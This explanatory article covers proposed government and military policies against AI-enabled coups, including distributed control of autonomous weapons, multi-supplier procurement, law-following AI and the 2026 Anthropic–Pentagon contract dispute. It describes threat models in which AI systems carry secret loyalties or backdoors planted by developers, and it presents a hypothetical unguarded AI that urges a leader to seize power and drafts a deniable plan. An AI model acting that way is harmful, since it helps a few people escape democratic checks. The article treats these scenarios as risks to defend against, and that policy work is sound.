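# Government and institutional policies proposed against AI-enabled coups

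## The threat the report describes and what it asks of governments

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, most often army officers or a leader already in office. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in established democracies. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the protection these democracies have had against coups. They use the term "AI-enabled coup" for one person or a few people seizing a state by having AI do work that once needed many human supporters. The research group Forethought published the report in April 2025. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

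The report warns of coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable AI. It makes no claim about how many of these people would want to seize a country, and describes the most likely plotter as someone who starts out wanting much less. A general would stage a military coup and send troops to take key buildings. A head of state would more likely attempt an executive coup, the end point of backsliding, in which a leader removes the checks on executive power step by step from within the political system. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. A coup by a technology company has very little precedent, and Davidson calls the idea more speculative. He knows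 of no arms manufacturer that has used its products against its own government, and he attributes this partly to the fact that the soldiers who operate the weapons do not work for the manufacturer.

The argument concerns AI systems well beyond those that existed in April 2025, ones that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack, and robots that can replace soldiers. It holds whether or not developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. A developer who can align a system to the public good can also align it to one person. If alignment fails, a plotter who wrongly believes the systems are obedient might still complete the coup, then lose power to them.

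### Why coups have needed other people

Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in treating a military coup as a contest over what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to fight each other, so each tries to join the side that will win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the broadcast, others begin to side with the plotters because they expect them to win. Very small forces have succeeded this way. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

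A coup may need only a few people to act, but a great many must stand aside, and officials and workers must keep the country running afterwards. An executive coup requires more from its helpers, since judges, civil servants and party allies have to go along with it for years. Each person who refuses leaves the plotter with one less helper and shows everyone else that the coup may fail.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional right to demand that martial law end. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered the army's special forces, among others, to force their way in and remove the people inside (Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). Yoon had denied giving the order, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies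 ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). Three days after the events, the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said that the defence minister had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had defied the order, which he judged "clearly illegal" (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024).

Less senior officers mattered as much. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reconstructs several of their decisions. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out but told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly sits. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to Seoul's airspace, refused three times to let the helicopters through because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the operation by 40 minutes. The helicopters landed at 23:40, and at 01:02 the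 lawmakers who had reached the chamber by then voted to end martial law. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, a military lawyer, advised that an order to her corps was illegal, and the corps sent no troops.

The case is good evidence that refusal can help stop a coup, but weaker evidence that refusal alone can. The Constitutional Court credited citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. In *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (2025), the former law professor Kwak Nohyun also credits the lawmakers who climbed the walls to vote and the members of Yoon's own side who joined them. Many people also obeyed. All seven lawyers at the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected to seizing the election commission's servers, yet troops still entered the commission's building and photographed its computer system. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, would not help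 arrest lawmakers, according to Won, but he did send police to the Assembly. Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court removed him for carrying out orders he knew were unlawful.

The criminal court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026 noted that his plan was not highly sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Yoon and the prosecutors both appealed. On 4 December 2026, an appeal court cut his sentence in a separate case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). That case concerned drones flown to Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law.

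Colonel Kim is probably the most telling example for the argument about AI. His job was to approve flights, and he asked a routine question. He did not face a crowd or have orders to use force. If software had been approving flights that night, the question would have come up only if a designer had thought to include it.

### Three ways AI could remove the check

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one leader above the law or the institution. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders. A president would not need to hide this arrangement. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state could present obedience to the commander-in-chief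 as the obvious default, since nobody has ever expected a drone to check whether an order is legal. He thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to prevent such an army, but he is not confident that its text, read line by line, would forbid one.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive might direct a company's AI systems to build secret loyalties into later systems, some of which the armed forces then buy. This route suits company leaders best because they hold no public office that would entitle them to demand obedience openly. In April 2025 the report described the deception that researchers could train into AI as basic and easy to discover. It warns that detection may fall behind, especially where auditors have weaker AI than the company they audit.

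Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. For example, a head of state might bring all frontier AI development into one agency and reserve its best systems for political strategy and legal manoeuvre, while the opposition and the courts have much weaker systems.

Of these factors, Davidson thinks singular loyalty in the armed forces could be enough by itself for a coup. He is much less sure about exclusive access, which a plotter would most obviously use to work out how to get loyal systems installed. A plotter would also not need to control the whole force. Davidson argues that if a tenth of the military's systems served the plotter and the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the tenth would win. This would resemble the 1967 coup in Dahomey, except that whoever wrote the systems' instructions would have decided in advance that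 the rest would do nothing.

### What the authors ask of governments

The remedies also fall into three classes. Rules for legitimate use set out what AI may and may not do for the people in charge of it. Technical enforcement makes those rules hard to evade, through measures such as refusal training, logging, security against insiders and audits for hidden loyalties. Empowering several actors means spreading information, decisions and access among them, so that no small group has the strongest systems to itself.

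Developers would do much of the work, and the report recommends that governments compel it through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. It also proposes tasks for governments themselves. It matches whole classes of remedy to the risk factors, so the table's pairings of single measures with risk factors are inferred from the report's explanations.

| Class of remedy | What governments should do | Risk factor it mainly addresses |
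|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use | Keep government AI from advancing partisan interests | Singular loyalty |
| Rules for legitimate use | Distribute control over military AI, so that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup | Singular loyalty |
| Rules for legitimate use | Use AI from several developers to build military systems | Secret loyalty |
| Technical enforcement | Require developers to adopt guardrails, security measures and audits | Secret loyalty; also misuse by insiders with exclusive access |
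| Technical enforcement | Secure government and military systems, with AI's help | Exclusive access to hacking capabilities |
| Empowering several actors | Increase oversight of developers | Exclusive access and secret loyalty |
| Empowering several actors | Avoid a single centralised project unless other risks demand it, and coup-proof any that goes ahead | Exclusive access |
| Empowering several actors | Work towards international cooperation in AI development | Exclusive access |

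These proposals offer the least independent protection against singular loyalty, the factor Davidson considers sufficient on its own. Both measures aimed at it are principles for the government's own conduct, and in many countries the executive would write them. A further defence is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. Developers would have to do this, though a legislature could require it.

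### Whether a plotter could remove the safeguards first

The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power, but it gives several reasons why they are still worth having.

One reply is that a leader cannot remove some safeguards alone. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and ending transparency or shared decision-making would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. This reply is sound where the other party is truly independent, but weaker against a sitting head of state, who can take the contract to a more compliant supplier or punish those who object. In Davidson's own scenario for an executive coup, the president has already made examples of people who pushed back.

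The South Korean case also shows that a safeguard a leader cannot remove can still depend on whether soldiers will help him obstruct it. Yoon could not abolish the Assembly's right to end martial law, so he tried to stop the Assembly from meeting, which required soldiers. The constitutional rule held partly because some of them were reluctant to act. It would have been much harder to uphold against a force of obedient machines.

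If engineers have already made a safeguard easy to work with, such as security that barely slows researchers down, a leader has little excuse for scrapping it. This helps only while leaders have to justify such decisions, and a war or an emergency gives them a justification. According to the report, scrutiny is likely to weaken in a crisis, and militaries are likely to rush systems into service.

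The report's point about opportunism holds up better. It suggests that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opening. In its hypothetical example, a leader first considers a coup after consulting an extremely capable AI without guardrails, which points out that seizing power would best serve the leader's aims and drafts a deniable plan. Restricting access to such systems before the temptation arises could prevent presidents and executives from forming the idea, but it would do nothing about a president who already intends to stay in power.

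The last reply is that people who do not know who will be in a position to seize power have a self-interested reason to support limits on everyone. The hope is that a consensus formed early would lead powerful people to keep one another in check. The report cites US presidents who declined to seek a third term and the Senate filibuster, which has survived although a simple majority could abolish it. This reasoning applies well to legislators who expect to be in the minority one day, but least of all to a sitting head of state, who knows exactly who holds power now. A president who cares about what successors might do could still accept limits, but the leaders who most need restraint are the least likely to reason that way.

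The appeals to uncertainty and to cost are therefore the weakest replies to an incumbent, and the appeal to uncertainty is only as strong as the institutions outside the executive. This favours statutes over directives that a president can revoke. Davidson and colleagues observe that laws are harder to establish and to remove than internal company policies. They want protections working by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and warn that such capabilities could arrive quickly. A legislature that waits for clear proof of the danger may therefore have time only for the measures that are easiest to undo.

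The report describes its candidate rules as preliminary, with "significant uncertainty" about which would work best. It is unclear how an AI system should interpret the law when rival authorities make contradictory claims about it, which is roughly the situation a coup creates. Some dangerous acts, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal and would need separate prohibitions. Strict rules that slow down ordinary work are also harder to adopt, and they give a power-seeking leader a respectable reason to repeal them.

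## Rules for commanding and buying autonomous weapons

Every order in a human army passes through officers who may refuse it, as Colonel Cho did in Seoul, and this limits what one person can do with the army. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, so one person could command a thousand of them from a single terminal. Davidson and colleagues want militaries to prevent this by distributing control of the weapons.

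Two proposed designs would limit how much autonomous force one person can command. In the first, the military keeps its existing hierarchy and puts each lower-level officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so a general who wants to use a large number of them has to go through those officers. In the second, many weapons act as one coordinated force, but an order takes effect only after several people approve it. Larger changes of objective could require more approvals, and a court could have the chance to veto unlawful orders. Neither design includes a figure for how much force is too much for one person to control.

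### How much protection the two designs give

A hypothetical example compares dividing command of drones among officers with requiring several officers to approve each order. Suppose ten officers each command 100 drones, and a coup needs 300 of the 1,000. If each officer independently has a 30% chance of complying with a plotter, the plotter gets the necessary three officers about 62% of the time. If five officers instead share command of all 1,000 drones and four must approve any order, the same 30% chance gives the plotter enough approvals only about 3% of the time.

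Most of that gap arises because the plotter has to win over three in ten people under separate command but four in five under joint approval. Dividing the drones among more officers does little on its own. With 100 officers commanding ten drones each, the plotter would still succeed about 54% of the time. If each officer's probability of complying were 0.2, though, the same change would cut the plotter's chance from 32% to about 1%. Separate command works well only when the share of willing officers is clearly smaller than the share of the force that a coup needs. A coup may need only a tiny share if everyone else stands aside, as the 60 troops in Dahomey showed. The weakness of joint approval is that a plotter who gets four signatures controls all 1,000 drones.

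Both calculations assume that the officers decide independently, which a competent plotter would prevent. A president or defence minister with influence over appointments can fill the posts with loyalists. In Singh's account of coups, officers also watch one another, so the rest are more likely to comply once the first few have.

| How the officers behave | Separate command: at least 3 of 10 comply | Joint approval: at least 4 of 5 comply |
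|---|---|---|
| Each complies independently with probability 0.3 | 62% | 3% |
| The plotter has picked them, and each complies with probability 0.8 | Over 99% | 74% |
| All decide the same way, with a 30% chance of complying | 30% | 30% |

Who appoints the approvers therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. Five generals who owe their careers to the same president give much less protection than the 3% figure suggests. The judge is the only approver in the sketch who would normally be outside the chain of command, but a judge can veto an order only if someone submits it before it takes effect.

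Joint approval also slows decisions in war. If each of the five officers has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, about 8% of legitimate orders will fail or arrive late for lack of the required four approvals. An enemy who kills two of the officers or jams their communications stops the whole force. No committee could vote on each shot at an incoming missile. The approvers could instead authorise a mission in advance, with limits on area and duration, and vote again only when a commander wants to change its purpose. This would limit the delay to decisions such as moving a force to the capital. It would fail if the approvers authorised a mission as broad as "defend the capital".

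### Where the weapons may fire, and who can stop them

Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, a strict ban on AI weapons firing on their own country's citizens. Fully autonomous weapons could fight abroad, but at home they could fight only foreign invaders or other AI systems. Only the human army would respond to a domestic insurrection. This rule is appealing because a weapon would not need to determine which of two rival authorities is lawful. It would need to do so if it were trained to refuse unlawful orders, which Davidson and colleagues recommend more firmly.

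The paper warns that the ban has dangerous edge cases, some of them easy to foresee. A leader who wants to use the weapons at home has a reason to invent an invasion, and Yoon's conviction over the drones sent to Pyongyang suggests how far a leader might go for a foreign pretext. Weapons that may not fire can still block roads and follow people while a small human detachment does the shooting. The ban would also stop autonomous weapons from defending a legislature against human soldiers. Above all, it depends on the state keeping a human army large enough for emergencies at home, and automation would shrink that army.

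Another proposal is a remote off-switch under human control. The switch should be hard-coded, so that shutting a weapon down does not depend on a neural network having learned the right behaviour. This is a sensible defence against secret loyalties, but whoever holds the switch could misuse it. In one coup scenario, a president hacks the military's AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. A president with sole control of the off-switches could do the same without hacking. Giving switches to many people would solve that problem, but an enemy would then need to capture or copy only one. A military could reduce both risks by letting any one of several institutions stop weapons inside the country, while requiring a joint decision to stop those fighting abroad.

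### Buying from several suppliers

Secret loyalties are also the reason for buying from several suppliers. Under the proposed test, no single supplier should provide enough systems for a coup, even if it has subverted all of them. In the example with 1,000 drones, three equal suppliers would fail this test, since each would have built about 333. Four would pass with 250 each, provided no two worked together.

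A military that buys drones from four manufacturers is still at risk if all four design them with one developer's AI, because that AI could put the same hidden loyalty or back door into every model. Davidson and colleagues think contractors could come to depend on one developer without anyone planning it, because they may have to use the leading developer's systems to stay competitive. Even AI with no hidden loyalty or back door could be dangerous if hurried design work reused the same software across most weapons, as an attacker might then need only a few vulnerabilities to take over the majority. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several AI developers, as well as several manufacturers, to supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons. A state can follow that advice only if it can buy from several developers of similar strength. If one is far ahead, the state would have to accept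 worse weapons from the others, and a military in an arms race will resist that.

Before deployment, many independent parties should test the weapons in a very wide range of scenarios, which the proposal describes as perhaps the most important step. Besides checking whether a drone hits the right target, testers would, for example, order it to surround a parliament and give it a plausible legal excuse. The standard would have to be very high, because a single bad response from a military system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The proposal would also extend the safeguards to any general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a military force, since a limit on weapons alone would not cover them.

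### The evidence from divided armies

Rulers have long divided their forces to prevent coups. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin defines counterbalancing as splitting a state's coercive power among competing organisations. A ruler adds a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia that reports to the regime outside the military chain of command. De Bruin's *6+1 Questions* (2021) describes how she used more than 2,200 sources to compile data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years for her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She combined statistical analysis with case studies, and included rulers who fell as well as those who survived because many earlier studies had examined only the successes.

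Counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail. But according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, it does not deter them, and creating a new force is associated with a statistically significant rise in the risk of an attempt the following year. De Bruin's explanation is that regular soldiers resent the new rival, though she concedes that her data cannot exclude the possibility that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. The kind of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk in the next year, while presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant effect. An armed counterweight also makes civil war more likely if an attempt occurs. De Bruin contrasts the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the one in 1965, which turned into a civil war.

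Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, writes that his own research left him "unimpressed" with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups, and he wants to know how the results on coup success change when it is measured differently. De Bruin checked whether military strength might explain her results and found only weak correlations.

How much of this applies to autonomous weapons depends on why divided forces make coups fail. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and considered two explanations. One is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, which makes it hard to plot together. The other is that members of a counterbalancing force have reason to resist a coup because they expect the new government to demote or disband them. She found the second much more prominent. Drones have no careers to protect, so any resistance has to come from the people in charge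 of them or from what developers have trained the drones to do. Separate command also differs from counterbalancing because all its officers belong to one hierarchy. De Bruin's evidence would better support giving some autonomous weapons to a different organisation, with its own commanders and its own future at stake.

The research covers traditional military coups in countries whose norms against coups are weaker than those of the United States, and De Bruin excludes "self-coups" by leaders already in office. Counterweights usually answer to the ruler, so a drone force under the president's direct control might stop a general's coup but would also be ideal for a president who refused to leave office. The danger of civil war could also be greater with machines, which lack soldiers' reluctance to fight one another.

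### What US rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It sets up a review process for these weapons and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

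U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan had already tried to put part of the directive into law. Her Senate bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced on 17 March, would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to employ lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement and supervision, or to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The secretary of defense could waive the rule on lethal force for a system for up to a year at a time, but would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the weapon is no more likely than a trained human operator to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent". The secretary would also have to notify Congress within five days.

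That test would make sense for preventing accidents, but it gives no protection against a coup. A drone that seizes a parliament on its commander's orders would pass because it did what the commander intended, whereas a human soldier might have refused.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed a more detailed system on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require the department to treat autonomous weapons and several other uses of AI as "high-consequence". An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each use in writing before deployment. That official would first have to ensure realistic testing, a legal review, adequate records, and clear procedures for operators to override the system or switch it off. The secretary would normally notify Congress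 15 days before the first deployment in each category and name the accountable decision-makers. The bill's list of security incidents includes tampering with training data and the discovery of back doors, which would cover the discovery of a secret loyalty. Gillibrand also wants to ban offensive fully autonomous weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

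The proposal with the best chance of becoming law is in the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. It largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted it. The draft would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Liang, each system would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository for reports of failures and near misses. A Pentagon office would test whether the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that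 office's funding by two-thirds. Davidson and colleagues want many independent parties involved, so testing by an office inside the department falls well short of their proposal.

Slotkin's draft bill would ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang judges these protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. They could still make an executive coup harder, since a president who wants to weaken opponents gradually would find military surveillance useful. However, they are only loosely related to a ban on firing at citizens, because the bill lists "targeting" beside tracking and profiling, which suggests that its drafters were thinking more of intelligence work than of gunfire.

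### The human in the loop may be the plotter

These provisions cover whether a person exercises judgement over a weapon, can switch it off and must answer for it, but none limits how many weapons that person may command. A president who personally approved every strike on the Capitol would satisfy a requirement for human judgement, and a general commanding a fleet of drones could meet a requirement for working off-switches while being the only person able to use them. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that the decision to launch nuclear weapons should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief". That is reasonable protection against a faulty machine, but it keeps control with one person instead of distributing it.

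The records and notices could help indirectly by showing members of Congress which autonomous systems the military is fielding and who is responsible for them, so that they can object before the force grows large. In an emergency, however, Gillibrand's bill would allow notice up to 48 hours after the first deployment. That could be too late in a crisis like the one in Seoul, which peaked within a single night.

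The Senate draft also provides for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Liang reports that the draft would mandate the command, while a Senate Armed Services Committee summary uses the word "permitting". The command would handle training, doctrine and interoperability, and other combatant commands would operate the weapons. This resembles separate command in that the officer who prepares the force would not direct it in battle. But one organisation would shape how all the weapons work together, and shared software or a shared weakness could spread from there. If Congress wanted to add distributed control to this bill, the obvious place would be the rules for the new command. Congress could, for instance, bar anyone from moving more than a set number of armed autonomous systems within the United States without the agreement of officials whom the president cannot dismiss.

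### The case against tighter limits, and where the bill stands

The military argument against such rules starts from foreign rivals, and even the senators who want limits accept much of it. Slotkin's bill opens by stating that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its military lead. The Coons-Reed bill would direct the department to maximise its use of AI and autonomy, citing an "urgent strategic imperative", according to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026). Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that dividing a force, known as counterbalancing, degrades a state's military capabilities because it redirects important resources. An enemy can also jam the link between a weapon and the people who must approve its orders.

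The Pentagon also argues that new law is unnecessary. During its dispute with the AI developer Anthropic in early 2026, it said that its guidelines already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or to decide autonomously to kill, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. That argument is weaker now that the Pentagon has orders to rewrite the directive. The argument from speed is much stronger, but it applies mainly to weapons fighting abroad. A limit on how much autonomous force one person can direct inside the country would do little to hinder the military in a foreign war if it exempted air defence.

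The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. Slotkin had told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that she expected the base text to include her proposals, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The House Armed Services Committee had approved a sparer version on 5 June. It would tell the Pentagon to update its own directive, addressing many of the same issues but deferring more to the department. Congress was still working on the defence bill on 3 December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering adding chip export controls to it. If the House approach prevails, the human-judgement requirement will stay in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

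## Rules for AI that does the work of government

A leader who wants to weaken opponents over several years needs tax inspectors, police officers and election officials more than drones. Most governments seldom use their legal powers in full because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to remove that limit, so a leader could enforce the law selectively against opponents and watch far more people. They worry most about AI loyal to the leader replacing officials in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

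They propose three rules for AI in ministries, police forces and intelligence services. Developers should train it to follow the law and the institution's procedures. Where possible, it should accept only orders that fit the institution's official purpose. And it should never serve the private or political interests of an official or a party, which rules out work on election campaigns.

Suppose a finance minister tells the tax agency's AI to audit only people who gave money to the opposition. The legality rule would block this order only where the law forbids officials to choose taxpayers by their politics. The official-purpose rule would block it even without such a law, because a donation is not evidence of unpaid tax. But the minister could get around that rule by giving a tax reason for the audits, and then only the non-partisan rule would prevent them.

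| Order to the tax agency's AI | Follow the law | Serve the official purpose | Serve no partisan interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only opposition donors | Refuse if the law bars political selection | Refuse | Refuse |
| Audit everyone with a certain kind of trust, which opposition donors happen to favour | Comply | Comply | Depends on why the minister chose trusts |
| Audit one named opposition donor after a credible tip | Comply | Comply | Comply, unless the agency ignores similar tips about the government's donors |

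The AI cannot settle the last two cases from the order alone. Davidson and colleagues accept that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, so they want reviewers to search the logs for patterns and compare them with each user's duties. If half of all political donors support the opposition, and 130 of the 200 donors the agency audits in a year are opposition donors, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 10,000 times. There could still be an innocent explanation, perhaps that the opposition's donors are richer, so the result justifies an investigation but not an automatic shutdown.

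Another proposed rule covers the model spec, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. The spec should contain no instructions to influence people without their knowledge, and anyone who deals with the system should be able to read it. A taxpayer in a dispute with a tax agency's chatbot could then check whether the chatbot is instructed to favor the agency.

### Law-following AI

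The legality rule has become a separate proposal called law-following AI, which Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors set out in a paper. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 follow-up to the coup report, describes the idea roughly as training government AI to follow the law and not just instructions. It leaves open which laws the AI should follow, how a system should decide whether an action is likely to break one, and where legislation should require this training.

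If the AI gives executive orders the same weight as statutes, a president can make it treat the donor audits as lawful by signing an order. The constitution and statutes would therefore have to rank above anything the executive can issue alone. Holding the AI to every minor regulation would make it useless, because it would stop work over each breach of a paperwork rule. A legislature could reserve outright refusal for serious matters, such as criminal law, elections and civil liberties, and have the AI refer smaller doubts to a human lawyer.

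An AI system will rarely be certain whether an order is legal, so it also needs a threshold for refusing. If it refuses only orders to which it gives more than a 50% chance of being illegal, it will carry out an order to which it gives a 40% chance. That may be tolerable for a parking fine, but not for the arrest of a legislator. The threshold should probably be lower when the harm is harder to undo.

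### When the rule is unclear

Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to settle ambiguous cases and see a danger in each. Developers could train AI to infer what the people who wrote a law or model spec intended. This would give those writers far too much power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. For example, an official who wrote "protect the revenue" into the tax agency's model spec might privately have meant it to cover ruining the opposition's donors, and the AI would act on that meaning.

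Another option is to appoint a committee to interpret the rules and train AI to predict its rulings. This seems natural for the law, since courts already interpret it, but people obey courts only within limits. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, the army would be unlikely to support it, but AI that deferred fully to the court would support it. A committee that AI obeyed in this way could stage a coup itself. The AI could instead predict what the members would decide if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but that is harder to define.

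AI could instead judge for itself which reading of the text is reasonable. The danger is a loophole nobody anticipated. Developers could train the system to treat loopholes as unreasonable, but the judgement calls would soon become difficult.

The paper does not choose among these options. Its fallback is to spend an extremely large amount of effort and computing power finding edge cases, including absurd and politically controversial ones, test both the AI and its written rules against them, and keep the principles that fail catastrophically least often. This is good advice, and legislators could see the verdicts before an agency deployed the system. But somebody has to decide which verdicts are correct, and that person acquires some of the power that makes authors and committees dangerous. Using examiners from several parties and institutions would reduce this problem.

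An AI that interpreted the law perfectly could still help with harmful acts that are legal. Misuse of AI for political ends can be hard to distinguish from ordinary lobbying, and a leader whose party controls the legislature can legalise an act before ordering it. Forethought suggests at least forbidding government AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order, but concedes that it is hard to assess whether an act does so. For example, a bill to enlarge the supreme court could be a routine reform or a step towards capturing the court, and an AI that refused to draft it would be overruling elected legislators. Law-following AI therefore protects much better against an open seizure of power than against democratic backsliding through legislation.

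### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because laws take time, Davidson and colleagues consider contracts between developers and governments one of the more practical ways to set such rules. They want both sides to have real bargaining power, including the power to veto particularly dangerous deployments. In a 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic tried to keep two contractual limits.

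American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use.

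In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every departmental contract for AI services, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. He threatened that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

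Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Yet Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who should have the final say.

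Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, with an order to remove Claude from the department's systems within 180 days. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement. By September the department had nearly completed its move to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

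Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws, and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also held that the designation went beyond what the first law allows, since that law concerns sabotage by an adversary. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin did not dispute the department's right to choose its suppliers, and had written in an earlier injunction that it was free to move to another developer by lawful means (Lin 2026).

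The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read a 2018 procurement security law to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

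Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The designation stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

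The majority's reasoning could apply to much more than terms of use. A developer that trains its model to refuse unlawful orders could also deny the department a function at a critical moment. Unless Congress requires such training, a secretary who dislikes it might be able to treat it as a supply chain risk.

### Who should decide what is lawful

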